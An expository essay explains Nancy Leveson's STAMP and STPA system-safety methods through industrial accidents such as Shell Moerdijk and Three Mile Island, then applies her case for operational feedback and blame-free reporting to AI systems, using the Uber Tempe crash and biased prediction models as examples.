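# Nancy Leveson's system safety and the use of feedback from AI incidents

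## Accidents as failures of control: the STAMP model and the STPA method

System safety is the engineering field that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, rather than of its individual parts. American aerospace engineers founded it in the 1950s, when existing safety methods were no longer adequate for missiles and military aircraft. Nancy Leveson, now a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started in computer science. In her first week on a university faculty, an engineer from Hughes Aircraft called her about a torpedo project and a problem he called "software safety", which she knew nothing about. Some thirty years later, in *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argued that accidents in general come from inadequate control, and that nobody can control a system without knowing how it is behaving. Writers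 on AI have since taken up this argument.

### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Most safety engineering rests on a simpler model, in which one failure causes the next until something breaks or explodes. Moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments hit whoever is nearby. An engineer using this chain model looks for a link to break, and might coat the metal, thicken it, or put up a mesh screen. This is good practice for a tank, and Leveson (2004) grants in an earlier journal paper that chain models work well when physical components fail.

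Leveson argues that many accidents now involve no failed component. Her standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The onboard software took the signals for touchdown and shut off the descent engines when the craft was still 40 metres up, according to the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The legs and the software both met their requirements, and the spacecraft crashed because of how they interacted.

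In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson argues that neither implies the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. The two properties can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often but may do more damage when it does. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can judge its safety only in the context of a particular plant.

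Whoever draws a chain of events also chooses where it starts. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables. The pilot, who had trained himself to steer with the engines alone, landed the plane, and no one died. Government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. Windsor had been a near miss, an event that could have caused a loss but did not. It had exposed the design flaw, but McDonnell Douglas did not use what it had learned because it had attributed the event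 to human error.

### The control loop

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, a loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour needed to avoid hazards, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when the system breaks its safety constraints because nothing enforces them adequately.

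Enforcement works through a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, takes control actions on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the state and behaviour of the process, and uses the model to choose its next action. In a human this is a mental model, and in software it may be a few variables. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current and target temperatures, while an air traffic controller's is much larger.

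Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller must satisfy. It must have a goal, which in STAMP means the safety constraints it must enforce. It must also be able to act on the process, observe its state, and have a model of it. The controller needs observations to keep its model accurate as the process changes. Leveson cites the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

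A competent controller can do something dangerous when the action is sensible given the process model but the model is wrong. Feedback can be missing, as it was for the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, leading to the deaths of 193 people. He could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, and his order to sail would have been right if they had been closed. Feedback can also be false. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and elsewhere, operators saw on the panel that a valve had moved as commanded when it had not, because the designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve. Feedback can also arrive late. Laboratory analysis of water samples detects contamination more accurately than a chlorine check but takes longer, so Leveson wants water utilities to use both.

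Feedback keeps a controller's process model accurate, and wrong process models explain a large share of the accidents in which no component failed. But good feedback does not guarantee safe control. A controller may ignore it or follow a flawed procedure, two controllers may give the same process conflicting commands, or a correct command may never reach the machinery.

### From operators to regulators

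A plant operator is also part of a process that someone else controls. Managers control operators through work instructions and training, company executives control managers through policy and budgets, and regulators control companies through standards and penalties. Leveson calls the whole hierarchy the safety control structure. Control passes down it, and feedback such as incident reports and audits passes up. The people who build a system and those who operate it also exchange information. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines which operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and the airlines have to tell the manufacturer how the aircraft actually perform.

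The four conditions apply at every level, though the process models differ. A refinery manager needs to know the state of the safety equipment and of staff training. The oil company's chief executive needs a less detailed picture that covers every refinery. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson maps three familiar management terms onto the loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority is the set of control actions available to it, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. This mapping makes some organisational faults easy to spot. A safety manager who must answer for a hazard but cannot stop production has responsibility without authority. A regulator that can fine a company but never hears about its incidents has authority but cannot observe what it regulates.

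A responsibility can also go unmet because each group assumes another group has it. A Milstar military satellite was lost because of a typing error on a tape of software data. Each group involved in testing had assumed that another group was testing with the real tape. Leveson requires that someone suitable hold each responsibility, but she does not conclude that every industry needs a government regulator. She would prefer company managers to hold these responsibilities because they directly control design and operation.

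On this view, an accident happens because the safety control structure could not adequately enforce its constraints, not because of a root cause. Most levels of that structure will have contributed. After two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the investigation identified 130 factors, and one officer was court-martialed and acquitted.

If every loss counts by definition as inadequate control, STAMP is too broad for any accident to refute. Its value therefore depends on whether it helps analysts find dangers that other methods overlook.

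### STPA, step by step

The main tool for that purpose is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for ways a system could cause a loss before one occurs. Leveson and Thomas teach it in four steps, using an airliner's wheel brakes as their example.

The analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. They list the losses (people die, the aircraft is damaged) and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if the aircraft decelerates too little on landing. The safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard: the aircraft must slow down at a set rate within a set time of landing. Brake failure is one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and listing it this early would narrow the search for other causes.

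Next, the analysts draw the safety control structure, which in this example puts the flight crew above an electronic brake control unit and that unit above the brakes. For each controller, they list its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and the feedback that would provide that information. The brake unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect when the aircraft is skidding. The drawing alone often reveals faults, such as controllers that lack the feedback they need to act safely, or feedback that goes to people who can't act on it.

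In the third step, the analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action can take four basic forms, a list that Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete.

| How a control action becomes unsafe | Example from the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking during the landing roll |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal take-off |
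| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Whether an action in this table is unsafe depends on its context; braking, for example, is unsafe only in some contexts. The analysts also assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe action even if a backup system might prevent an accident.

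In the last step, engineers identify why each unsafe control action might occur and why a safe one might not be carried out. For example, the brake unit might not brake on landing because its process model still has the aircraft in the air. The wheels may be skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly to trigger the touchdown signal, even though every component works. The engineers can turn each such scenario into a design requirement or a test.

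CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the STAMP model to past accidents and incidents. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts identify the safety responsibilities of each component in the safety control structure, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for those actions, and the flaws in its process model.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 two explosions wrecked a unit of Shell's petrochemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. People heard them 20 kilometres away, according to Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*. Two workers were slightly injured, and DutchNews.nl (2019) quotes a prosecutor who said it was "pure luck" that a major disaster was avoided. Leveson analysed the accident in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, written for a European Union benchmarking exercise, and the accident is the main example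 in her 2026 paper.

Shell had stopped the unit briefly to replace the catalyst pellets in its reactors and was starting it up again. The procedure included warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone involved believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, giving off heat and gas, and hotspots formed that the reactor's few temperature sensors could not detect. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure climbed too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor burst. Leveson stresses that every protective device had worked as designed up to that moment.

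The operators look bad in hindsight because they added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and neither responded to the alarms nor used the manual trip switches. Many accident reports would have stopped at these errors. But the operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, which is hard to work out under such conditions. Shell had configured the control software for normal running, so it gave little or no help during a start-up, and nobody had trained these operators for one. Operators without enough experience had written the work instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them. The operators running the start-up met two of the four conditions, since they had a goal and a switch that would have stopped the process, but they could not observe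 the reactor properly and their model of it was wrong.

Designers and managers shared a wrong model, in which the liquid was inert. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, traces this belief to a 1977 reactivity test, done at 130°C with the catalyst then in use. The catalyst later changed and nobody repeated the test. At a meeting described in KIVI's *Boom what happened*, a Shell safety engineer said the company had left this reaction out of its experiments on runaway reactions because the liquid was supposed to be inert. Shell therefore did not run the test that would have corrected the belief.

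Experience could have corrected it too. Leveson writes that the new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions happened to prevent an explosion. Those incidents did not change the hazard analysis at Moerdijk. Leveson could not tell from the accident report whether the incidents were missing from Shell's safety information system, whether the designers never checked it, or whether they checked and decided the incidents did not apply to their plant. Each possibility would call for a different fix. Government inspectors were no better placed to notice the problem. On their annual visits, they confirmed that Shell had the right procedures on paper and made a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

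Moerdijk is better as an illustration of STAMP than as evidence for it. Leveson worked from the official report, the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), and she praises the Board for going well beyond a list of failures. The Board did not use her model, but it had already found, according to DutchNews.nl, that Shell was not fully aware of the risks and had not learned from previous incidents.

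### STPA against HAZOP

A harder test is to have analysts look for a flaw they have not been told about. Jamal and colleagues did this in 2022 at a fertiliser plant, comparing STPA with HAZOP, the hazard and operability study that the process industries have relied on for about sixty years. A HAZOP team goes through a design and asks what would happen if conditions differed from what the designers intended, such as no flow in a pipe. The details of the comparison come from Leveson, who created STPA.

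The system was a real unit for removing carbon dioxide, under both automatic and human control. A qualified HAZOP team, led by facilitators with decades of experience, had analysed it before the plant opened, and independent reviewers had checked the results for gaps. The analysis produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures. But it missed the requirement that the valve supplying seal gas must shut when the methanator (a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane) trips. The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running.

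A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members knew nothing of the fire and worked only from material that had existed before the plant opened, though they could ask specific questions about the design as the analysis raised them. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the system less well. Both methods found the ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked or failed valve. Only STPA identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that the plant later adopted. It also covered problems that the HAZOP had not considered adequately: missing or unsafe logic in the automation, conflicting commands from several controllers, operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do, and controllers that lacked the feedback to decide safely.

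That result is impressive, but it comes from a single case, and the choice of case favoured STPA because the researchers applied it to a system where an incident had already occurred despite a HAZOP. The study therefore cannot show how often HAZOP misses such flaws, or how often STPA would. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas claimed that STPA had found everything the older methods found, and more, in all of the many evaluations they knew of. Leveson is more cautious about HAZOP in her 2026 paper. She says that there are very few scientific comparisons between the two methods and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, and she calls for more, including on what each method costs.

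## How safety information should travel once a system is in use

The owners of the fertiliser plant discovered the gap in their hazard analysis when hydrogen caught fire. Leveson expects any hazard analysis to have gaps. Even a sound one goes out of date as equipment wears, staff find quicker ways of working and conditions around the system change. She writes that a safety programme is in some ways more important after a system enters service than during its development. Organisations often act as if the opposite were true. NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational after its test flights and then cut back several of its safety and quality groups, apparently because it thought routine flights needed less of their work. The official report on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 called that reasoning faulty.

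### Closing the loop

One of the two purposes of feedback from operation is to expose flaws in the original hazard analysis and design. McDonnell Douglas estimated that a DC-10 would both lose engine power and suffer damage to its wing slats during take-off less than once in a billion flights. This happened four times in the aircraft's first few years, and nobody was alarmed until it led to an accident. Leveson thinks even one occurrence should have made someone doubt the calculation.

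The other job is to detect unsafe changes before they cause a loss. In the years before US fighters shot down two US helicopters over Iraq, the controllers aboard the Air Force's radar planes stopped handing off helicopters that entered or left the no-fly zone. They also stopped using the coded destination names that helicopter pilots still sent them. Safety in the zone depended on the assumption that the controllers knew about every aircraft in it, and nobody noticed before the shootdown that this was no longer true.

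Leveson describes the loop that should catch such changes as a sequence of steps. Applied to the no-fly zone, it might have run like this:

1. **Assign responsibility.** One officer answers for the rule that controllers hand off every aircraft.
2. **Collect data.** The officer's staff compare helicopter flights with the controllers' records.
3. **Analyse it.** They work out whether the missing handoffs are lapses or the new routine.
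4. **Update process models.** Commanders stop believing that the controllers know where the helicopters are.
5. **Act.** They restore the handoffs, or redesign the procedure if the controllers had good reason to drop it.
6. **Tell other controllers.** Fighter and helicopter crews learn that the picture they rely on is incomplete.
7. **Measure the effect.** The officer checks later whether the handoffs are happening.

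In a closed feedback loop, information from operation reaches someone able to act, that person changes a control, and someone checks the effect. Some corrections go deeper than others. When a relief valve fails because of a bad design, most companies replace the valve. A more thorough company replaces every valve of that design. Leveson wants companies to also find out how the engineers came to approve the design, because the same weakness in their process may have produced other flaws.

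A reorganisation can break a feedback loop that used to work. Before the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, was contaminated, the provincial government privatised its water-testing laboratory without considering how this would affect the information reaching its environment ministry. Leveson therefore wants companies to assess organisational changes for safety, as they would changes to machinery.

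### Choosing what to watch

In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month at the time. Leveson (2015) writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that none of them helped to predict the loss or showed that the programme was moving towards higher risk.

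The programme's own hazard records would have been more informative. Foam had been coming off the tank for most of the Shuttle's working life. Engineers had identified the hazard during development and tried to fix it, and when the fixes failed, managers waived the requirement before each flight. By 2003 they were regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical failure modes, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. The programme had also changed its rules so that engineers reopened a hazard analysis only when the design changed, and no longer after an anomaly in flight such as falling foam.

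Leveson doubts that a few general figures, such as the maintenance backlog or the number of days since the last injury, can warn of a major accident in any plant, as many companies hope. Injury counts reflect occupational safety, which can be good at a plant that is close to exploding. She argues that tracking leaks, as the process industries often do, would not have revealed the rising risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. She also points out that decades of research on general indicators have produced little. That record supports her doubt but doesn't prove it right, and she allows that some general indicators may be useful.

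Leveson is more critical of the advice to "be mindful of weak signals", which is common in the literature on high-reliability organisations. She contrasted her approach with that school's practices in *Safety-III* (2026). A weak signal is just noise before an accident, and it looks like a signal only to people who know what happened next. Telling staff to watch for them gives managers a pretext to blame staff afterwards. Staff who understand the particular hazards of their system know what to look for.

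The information collected should therefore depend on the system's own hazards, safety constraints and design assumptions. A hazard analysis shows that a design is safe only under certain assumptions, and when one of them stops being true, the design may be unsafe even though nothing has broken. One example is TCAS, an airborne system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers had to protect aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. They based these limits partly on the performance of aircraft at the time, so faster aircraft would call for a new analysis. The designers also let pilots switch off the climb and descend instructions, assuming that pilots would do so only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. An airline can check whether this assumption holds for its own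 pilots.

Leveson builds her leading indicators on such assumptions, adapting a planning method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act. Her example is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Designers had assumed that two ground controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if it contradicted a controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. But the Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time. The airline had long failed to provide the training, and apparently nobody was checking. It is unknown whether pilots had disobeyed TCAS before, because nobody had collected that information.

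Each indicator needs an assumption, a way to check it, a time to check it and an action to take if it fails. After *Columbia*, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority to review safety decisions separately from budgets and schedules. If its reviews took too long, engineers might start to work around them, so the time a review takes is a suitable indicator. One person collects the figure, and if it rises significantly, NASA looks for the cause and changes the procedure. Leveson wants organisations to decide on the action in advance because people tend to explain away bad news when it arrives.

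Leveson decides which assumptions to watch by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life. She does not try to estimate how likely that is, because such estimates have a poor record. Boeing's 787 programme assumed one lithium-ion battery incident in 10 million flight hours and had two in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the expected rate. The drawback of her approach is a long list. An early version of the method, applied to NASA's new authority, identified 250 potential risks, though most did not need continual monitoring. At a drinking-water plant, Dokas and colleagues used a related method to identify 43 warning signs. Staff already used six of them, and managers added 14 to the plant's safety system. The trial shows that the method produces signs that practitioners find useful. It did not test whether the signs appear before accidents, and Leveson says that more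 careful evaluations are needed.

### Audits and investigations

Before anything goes wrong, an audit can show whether people still enforce the safety constraints, whether the design assumptions still hold and whether managers' beliefs about the system are accurate. But an outside auditing firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and staff who expect a visit can improve their practices for it and return to their old ones the next day.

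An honest audit is useless if nobody acts on it. In 1982 an audit of Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, found leaking valves, faulty pressure gauges and a dead alarm at the flare tower. The plant's manager said the company had made all the recommended improvements, but nobody verified this. Two years later the plant released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. By then the plant had also switched off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. Leveson notes that the plant raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match the higher temperature, and so lost its early warning. She writes that audits at BP's Texas City refinery also identified serious risks, but nobody intervened before the explosion there.

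Leveson's remedy is what she calls a participatory audit, whose findings are not used to punish anyone. People from the audited process help write the rules and sit on the team with experts from other parts of the organisation. The team discusses problems and solutions on the spot instead of saving them for a written report, and it audits senior managers as well as operators. Leveson also wants an independent, sufficiently senior group to control the audits, perhaps because insiders have loyalties of their own.

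Leveson's example of success is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy had lost fifteen submarines outside combat since 1915. By the time of her 2011 book, it had lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. The programme also changed how the Navy designed and inspected submarines, so its record does not show how much the audits contributed.

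Investigations should explain why an event happened and therefore which controls to change. They go wrong when investigators look for a single root cause. Leveson says the belief in a root cause is attractive because it gives people the illusion that they can prevent the accident from recurring by removing that cause. The root cause investigators name also tends to be an operator or a piece of equipment, which management can replace without spending much or questioning its own decisions. She recommends that investigations be done by teams trained in CAST, her accident analysis method, who do not depend on local managers for money or promotion. Local staff should take part. Each recommendation then needs a person responsible for it, a deadline, and someone to check that the change worked. If the same cause turns up again, investigators should ask why the first correction failed.

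### Reports and the fear of blame

Reporting systems collect problems that people notice in their daily work and that audits and investigations would otherwise miss. Accident reports often find that someone noticed a problem before the loss but never entered it in the official system. In August 2006 a Comair flight took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. Temporary changes to the taxi routes had already confused other crews that week. They had also confused some maintenance workers, who feared an accident but did not know how to tell anyone who could do something about it.

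When staff don't report problems, investigators usually recommend reminding or training them to do so. Leveson expects this to work only briefly, because it doesn't address why they stay silent. One reason is a clumsy reporting system, with a separate login and a form that requires irrelevant details but has no space to describe the problem. A large air traffic control project solved this by letting staff report a problem by copying the safety engineers on the email they would have sent anyway.

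Another reason people don't report problems is that earlier reports got no answer. Leveson wants the organisation to acknowledge and thank the reporter, and later explain what it did. If it has not resolved the problem within a reasonable time, it should say so.

Fear can make safety reports unreliable. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, workers felt able to raise safety concerns with managers on board, but expected reprisals if they took them to the division or head office. Many entered false data into the rig's safety tracking system, which distorted the company's view of its own risk. Rewards can do similar damage. A scheme in the California construction industry gave rewards to workers with the fewest reported incidents, so they kept quiet about small accidents and near misses. These went uninvestigated, and managers believed that sites were becoming safer. Leveson would instead reward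 workers for reporting incidents.

Leveson concludes that people who report honest mistakes must not be blamed for them. She draws on the "just culture" movement, which began in aviation and holds that an organisation gains more by learning from a mistake than by punishing the person who made it. She argues that this approach spreads accountability, since managers who created the pressure and designers who made the error easy must answer too. This is her reply to the usual objection that it leaves nobody accountable. Gross negligence still deserves punishment, so someone has to decide which mistakes are honest, and staff will report freely only if they trust that person.

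### Three Mile Island as an open loop

The valve that misled the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had stuck open. In the previous nine years, eleven valves of the same kind had stuck open at other plants. A year earlier, another American plant had gone through a similar sequence of events.

The nuclear industry had collected the data, because American plant operators had to send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a Licensee Event Report whenever something irregular happened. But the NRC did not analyse the reports consistently, and it studied some important safety issues without resolving them. Babcock and Wilcox, the engineering firm that built Three Mile Island, had no formal procedure for reviewing the reports on its plants. Engineers had warned that operators were learning the wrong response to certain conditions, but the training did not change. The feedback therefore stopped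 at analysis, and the people running Three Mile Island never received the lesson from the earlier valve failures, so their mental models stayed wrong.

Before the accident, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already criticised the NRC for neglecting the reports, so its criticism did not depend on hindsight about which reports mattered. The NRC took no corrective action until after the accident. Herman Dieckamp, president of the company that owned the plant, later said that "the inadequacies of that experience feedback loop" had made the plant vulnerable.

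After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry improved how it evaluated and followed up event reports. It also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reviews plants, accredits training, analyses events and passes the results to other operators. Plants began to review their own small defects and near misses to find causes and choose corrections. The NRC sometimes forced plants to act. In 1996, because known problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had gone uncorrected, it ordered the plant to stay closed until managers could show that staff were able to raise safety concerns. Leveson calls all this real progress, though Millstone shows that feedback could still fail within a plant seventeen years after the accident.

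### What aviation's reports can and cannot show

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), depends on voluntary reports. Pilots and others who report a mistake receive limited protection from punishment. The system gathers a much wider range of information than the nuclear event reports, and it has led to quick correction of unsafe airport conditions and to better air traffic procedures.

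A single ASRS report can reveal a real hazard, but the number of reports does not show how common that hazard is. Reporters describe events in their own words and offer their own theories of the cause, and there are few ways to check whether they are right. The protection given to reporters also influences what they report. In a NASA study of nine years of helicopter incidents, violations of federal regulations were by far the largest category. This may mean that helicopter crews often break the rules, or that people who have broken one are especially keen to file a report.

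Airlines fill part of this gap with Flight Operational Quality Assurance, in which they share recorded data from all their flights with one another and the FAA. The recordings show trends without relying on people to report their own mistakes. Names are removed early, but a gatekeeper, usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can identify a crew for a limited time if analysts need to ask what happened.

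In another programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee of company managers, an FAA inspector and usually a union representative examines each report and decides what controls to add. The committee accepts only reports of unintentional violations, and excludes those involving crimes, substance abuse or falsified records. Employees whose reports it accepts need not fear punishment from their employer or the FAA.

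### The safety information system

Findings from all these channels need to go into what Leveson calls the safety information system, an organisation's shared record of its hazards and what it has done about them. It holds the safety plan, the constraints and design assumptions, the hazard analyses and audit results, and the status of every known hazard. It also holds incident reports with the corrective actions taken, lessons from earlier projects and analyses of trends. In control terms, it is a shared process model that managers, engineers and operators can use to correct their own models.

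Safety information systems often disappoint. Staff may filter the data before entering them, or decision-makers may be unable to find what they need in a usable form. Some systems fall out of use when the people who started them move to other work. Leveson reports one success at Boeing, where recorded lessons from earlier aircraft were credited with a tenfold cut in the cost of maintenance due to corrosion and fatigue. Her source is a personal communication, and the figure measures money saved rather than accidents prevented.

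She also cites the safety researcher Urban Kjellén, who concluded that an effective safety information system was second only to top management's concern for safety in distinguishing safe companies from otherwise similar unsafe ones. Leveson refers to a chapter he published in 1987 but doesn't report how many companies he compared or how large the differences were. Kjellén had published an evaluation of safety information systems at six firms in 1982. If the ranking rests on that evaluation, six firms would be a weak basis for ranking many factors.

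An older study, Shafai-Sahrai's *An Inquiry into Factors That Might Explain Differences in Occupational Accident Experience* (1971), does make a comparison of this kind, though it is unclear whether Kjellén drew on it. It examined eleven pairs of firms in Michigan. The firms in each pair were in the same industry and of similar size, but one had a higher injury rate. Firms that kept better accident records had considerably fewer injuries, and top managers at the safer firms were more involved in safety. But the safer firms also tended to offer recreation programmes and employ more married workers, so good record-keeping may be just another sign of a well-run company. The study also measured work injuries, which Leveson considers a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

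## Why system-safety writers want the same feedback for AI

Leveson's cases come mostly from aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, applies her argument to AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and works out what each would mean for AI. Three of them carry the case for feedback. Lesson 1 is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, lesson 6 that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, and lesson 7 that blame is the enemy of safety. Laid out in premises, the case is:

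1. Harm from AI arises in use, through interactions that tests of the model do not cover.
2. A system in use drifts towards higher risk, so even a good analysis made before release goes out of date.
3. Designers and regulators therefore need to learn how the system behaves in operation.
4. What they learn prevents harm only if someone has the power to act on it and does so.

If all four hold, AI needs the audits, investigations and reporting systems that Leveson requires elsewhere, and their findings must reach people who can change the system. This is a claim about which jobs someone has to do, not a draft law.

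### Good models in harmful systems

Dobbe counts the people who use an AI model, and the institutions around them, as parts of the AI system. Predictive policing shows why. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a statistical test for bias. But if officers already police some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will still make more arrests there. Retraining the model on those arrests brings the bias back. A test of the model alone would miss this, because part of the cause is how the police work.

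*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from healthcare (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). Developers in the United States built a model to pick out patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, but did not see that using cost had introduced it.

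An unreliable model can also be part of a safe system. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe (2025) gives this example in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. That report deals mainly with technical safeguards, but it supports the first premise by finding that existing risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Kroll and colleagues say that good results on model tests are still necessary, but don't establish safety.

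### The Tempe crash

For lesson 6, Dobbe relies on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences against accidents tend to erode when pressure to cut costs dominates. Investigators often conclude that the accident had been "waiting for its release".

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency once a crash was unavoidable, and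 relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop watching it. Uber had no adequate measures against this. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its safety drivers to one per car, while other companies used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

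That cut is the kind of change lesson 6 warns about. With one person in the car, the safety of the tests depended heavily on the assumption that the driver would keep watching the road. Leveson would want someone to check that assumption. Uber had a way to check it, using a camera in the car that pointed at the driver, but the NTSB judged the company's oversight of its drivers ineffective.

The crash also helps to explain why Dobbe separates two kinds of feedback. The car had plenty of real-time feedback, since its sensors followed Herzberg until it hit her. This feedback helps the controller, here the software and the driver together, to choose the next action within the existing design. It does not reveal flaws in the design, such as software that copes badly with people crossing between junctions. Better sensors would not have shown Uber's managers that one driver was too few. Engineers,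 managers and regulators need slower feedback, from audits, investigations and reports, to reconsider the design, tighten the safety constraints and reassign responsibilities.

The slower feedback loop did eventually lead to changes. Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. By Uber's own estimate, which it gave to the NTSB, its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The changes show that Uber could correct the problems, and the NTSB wrote that the company had anticipated the risk from its software's limitations. No one can know whether an audit in 2017 would have led to the same changes.

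Regulators were no better informed. The federal road safety agency had published three versions of a policy on automated vehicles, and none included a way to evaluate an automated driving system. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors in the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Lesson 7 is a warning against blaming only the driver, because punishing her does nothing to correct Uber's staffing or software.

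### Findings that nobody acts on

Organisations often already have information about a hazard. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a panic among depositors destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues also cite Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

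System-safety writers apply the same reasoning to the documents and audits now common in AI. A record of how developers built a dataset does little unless people use it to settle requirements, decide whether to deploy a system and investigate what went wrong. Otherwise, keeping the record can become a ritual, or even hide risks among irrelevant documents. An audit by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, is of little use if executives routinely release products that fail it. Appointing an internal critic has the same weakness, since experiments on teams found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality.

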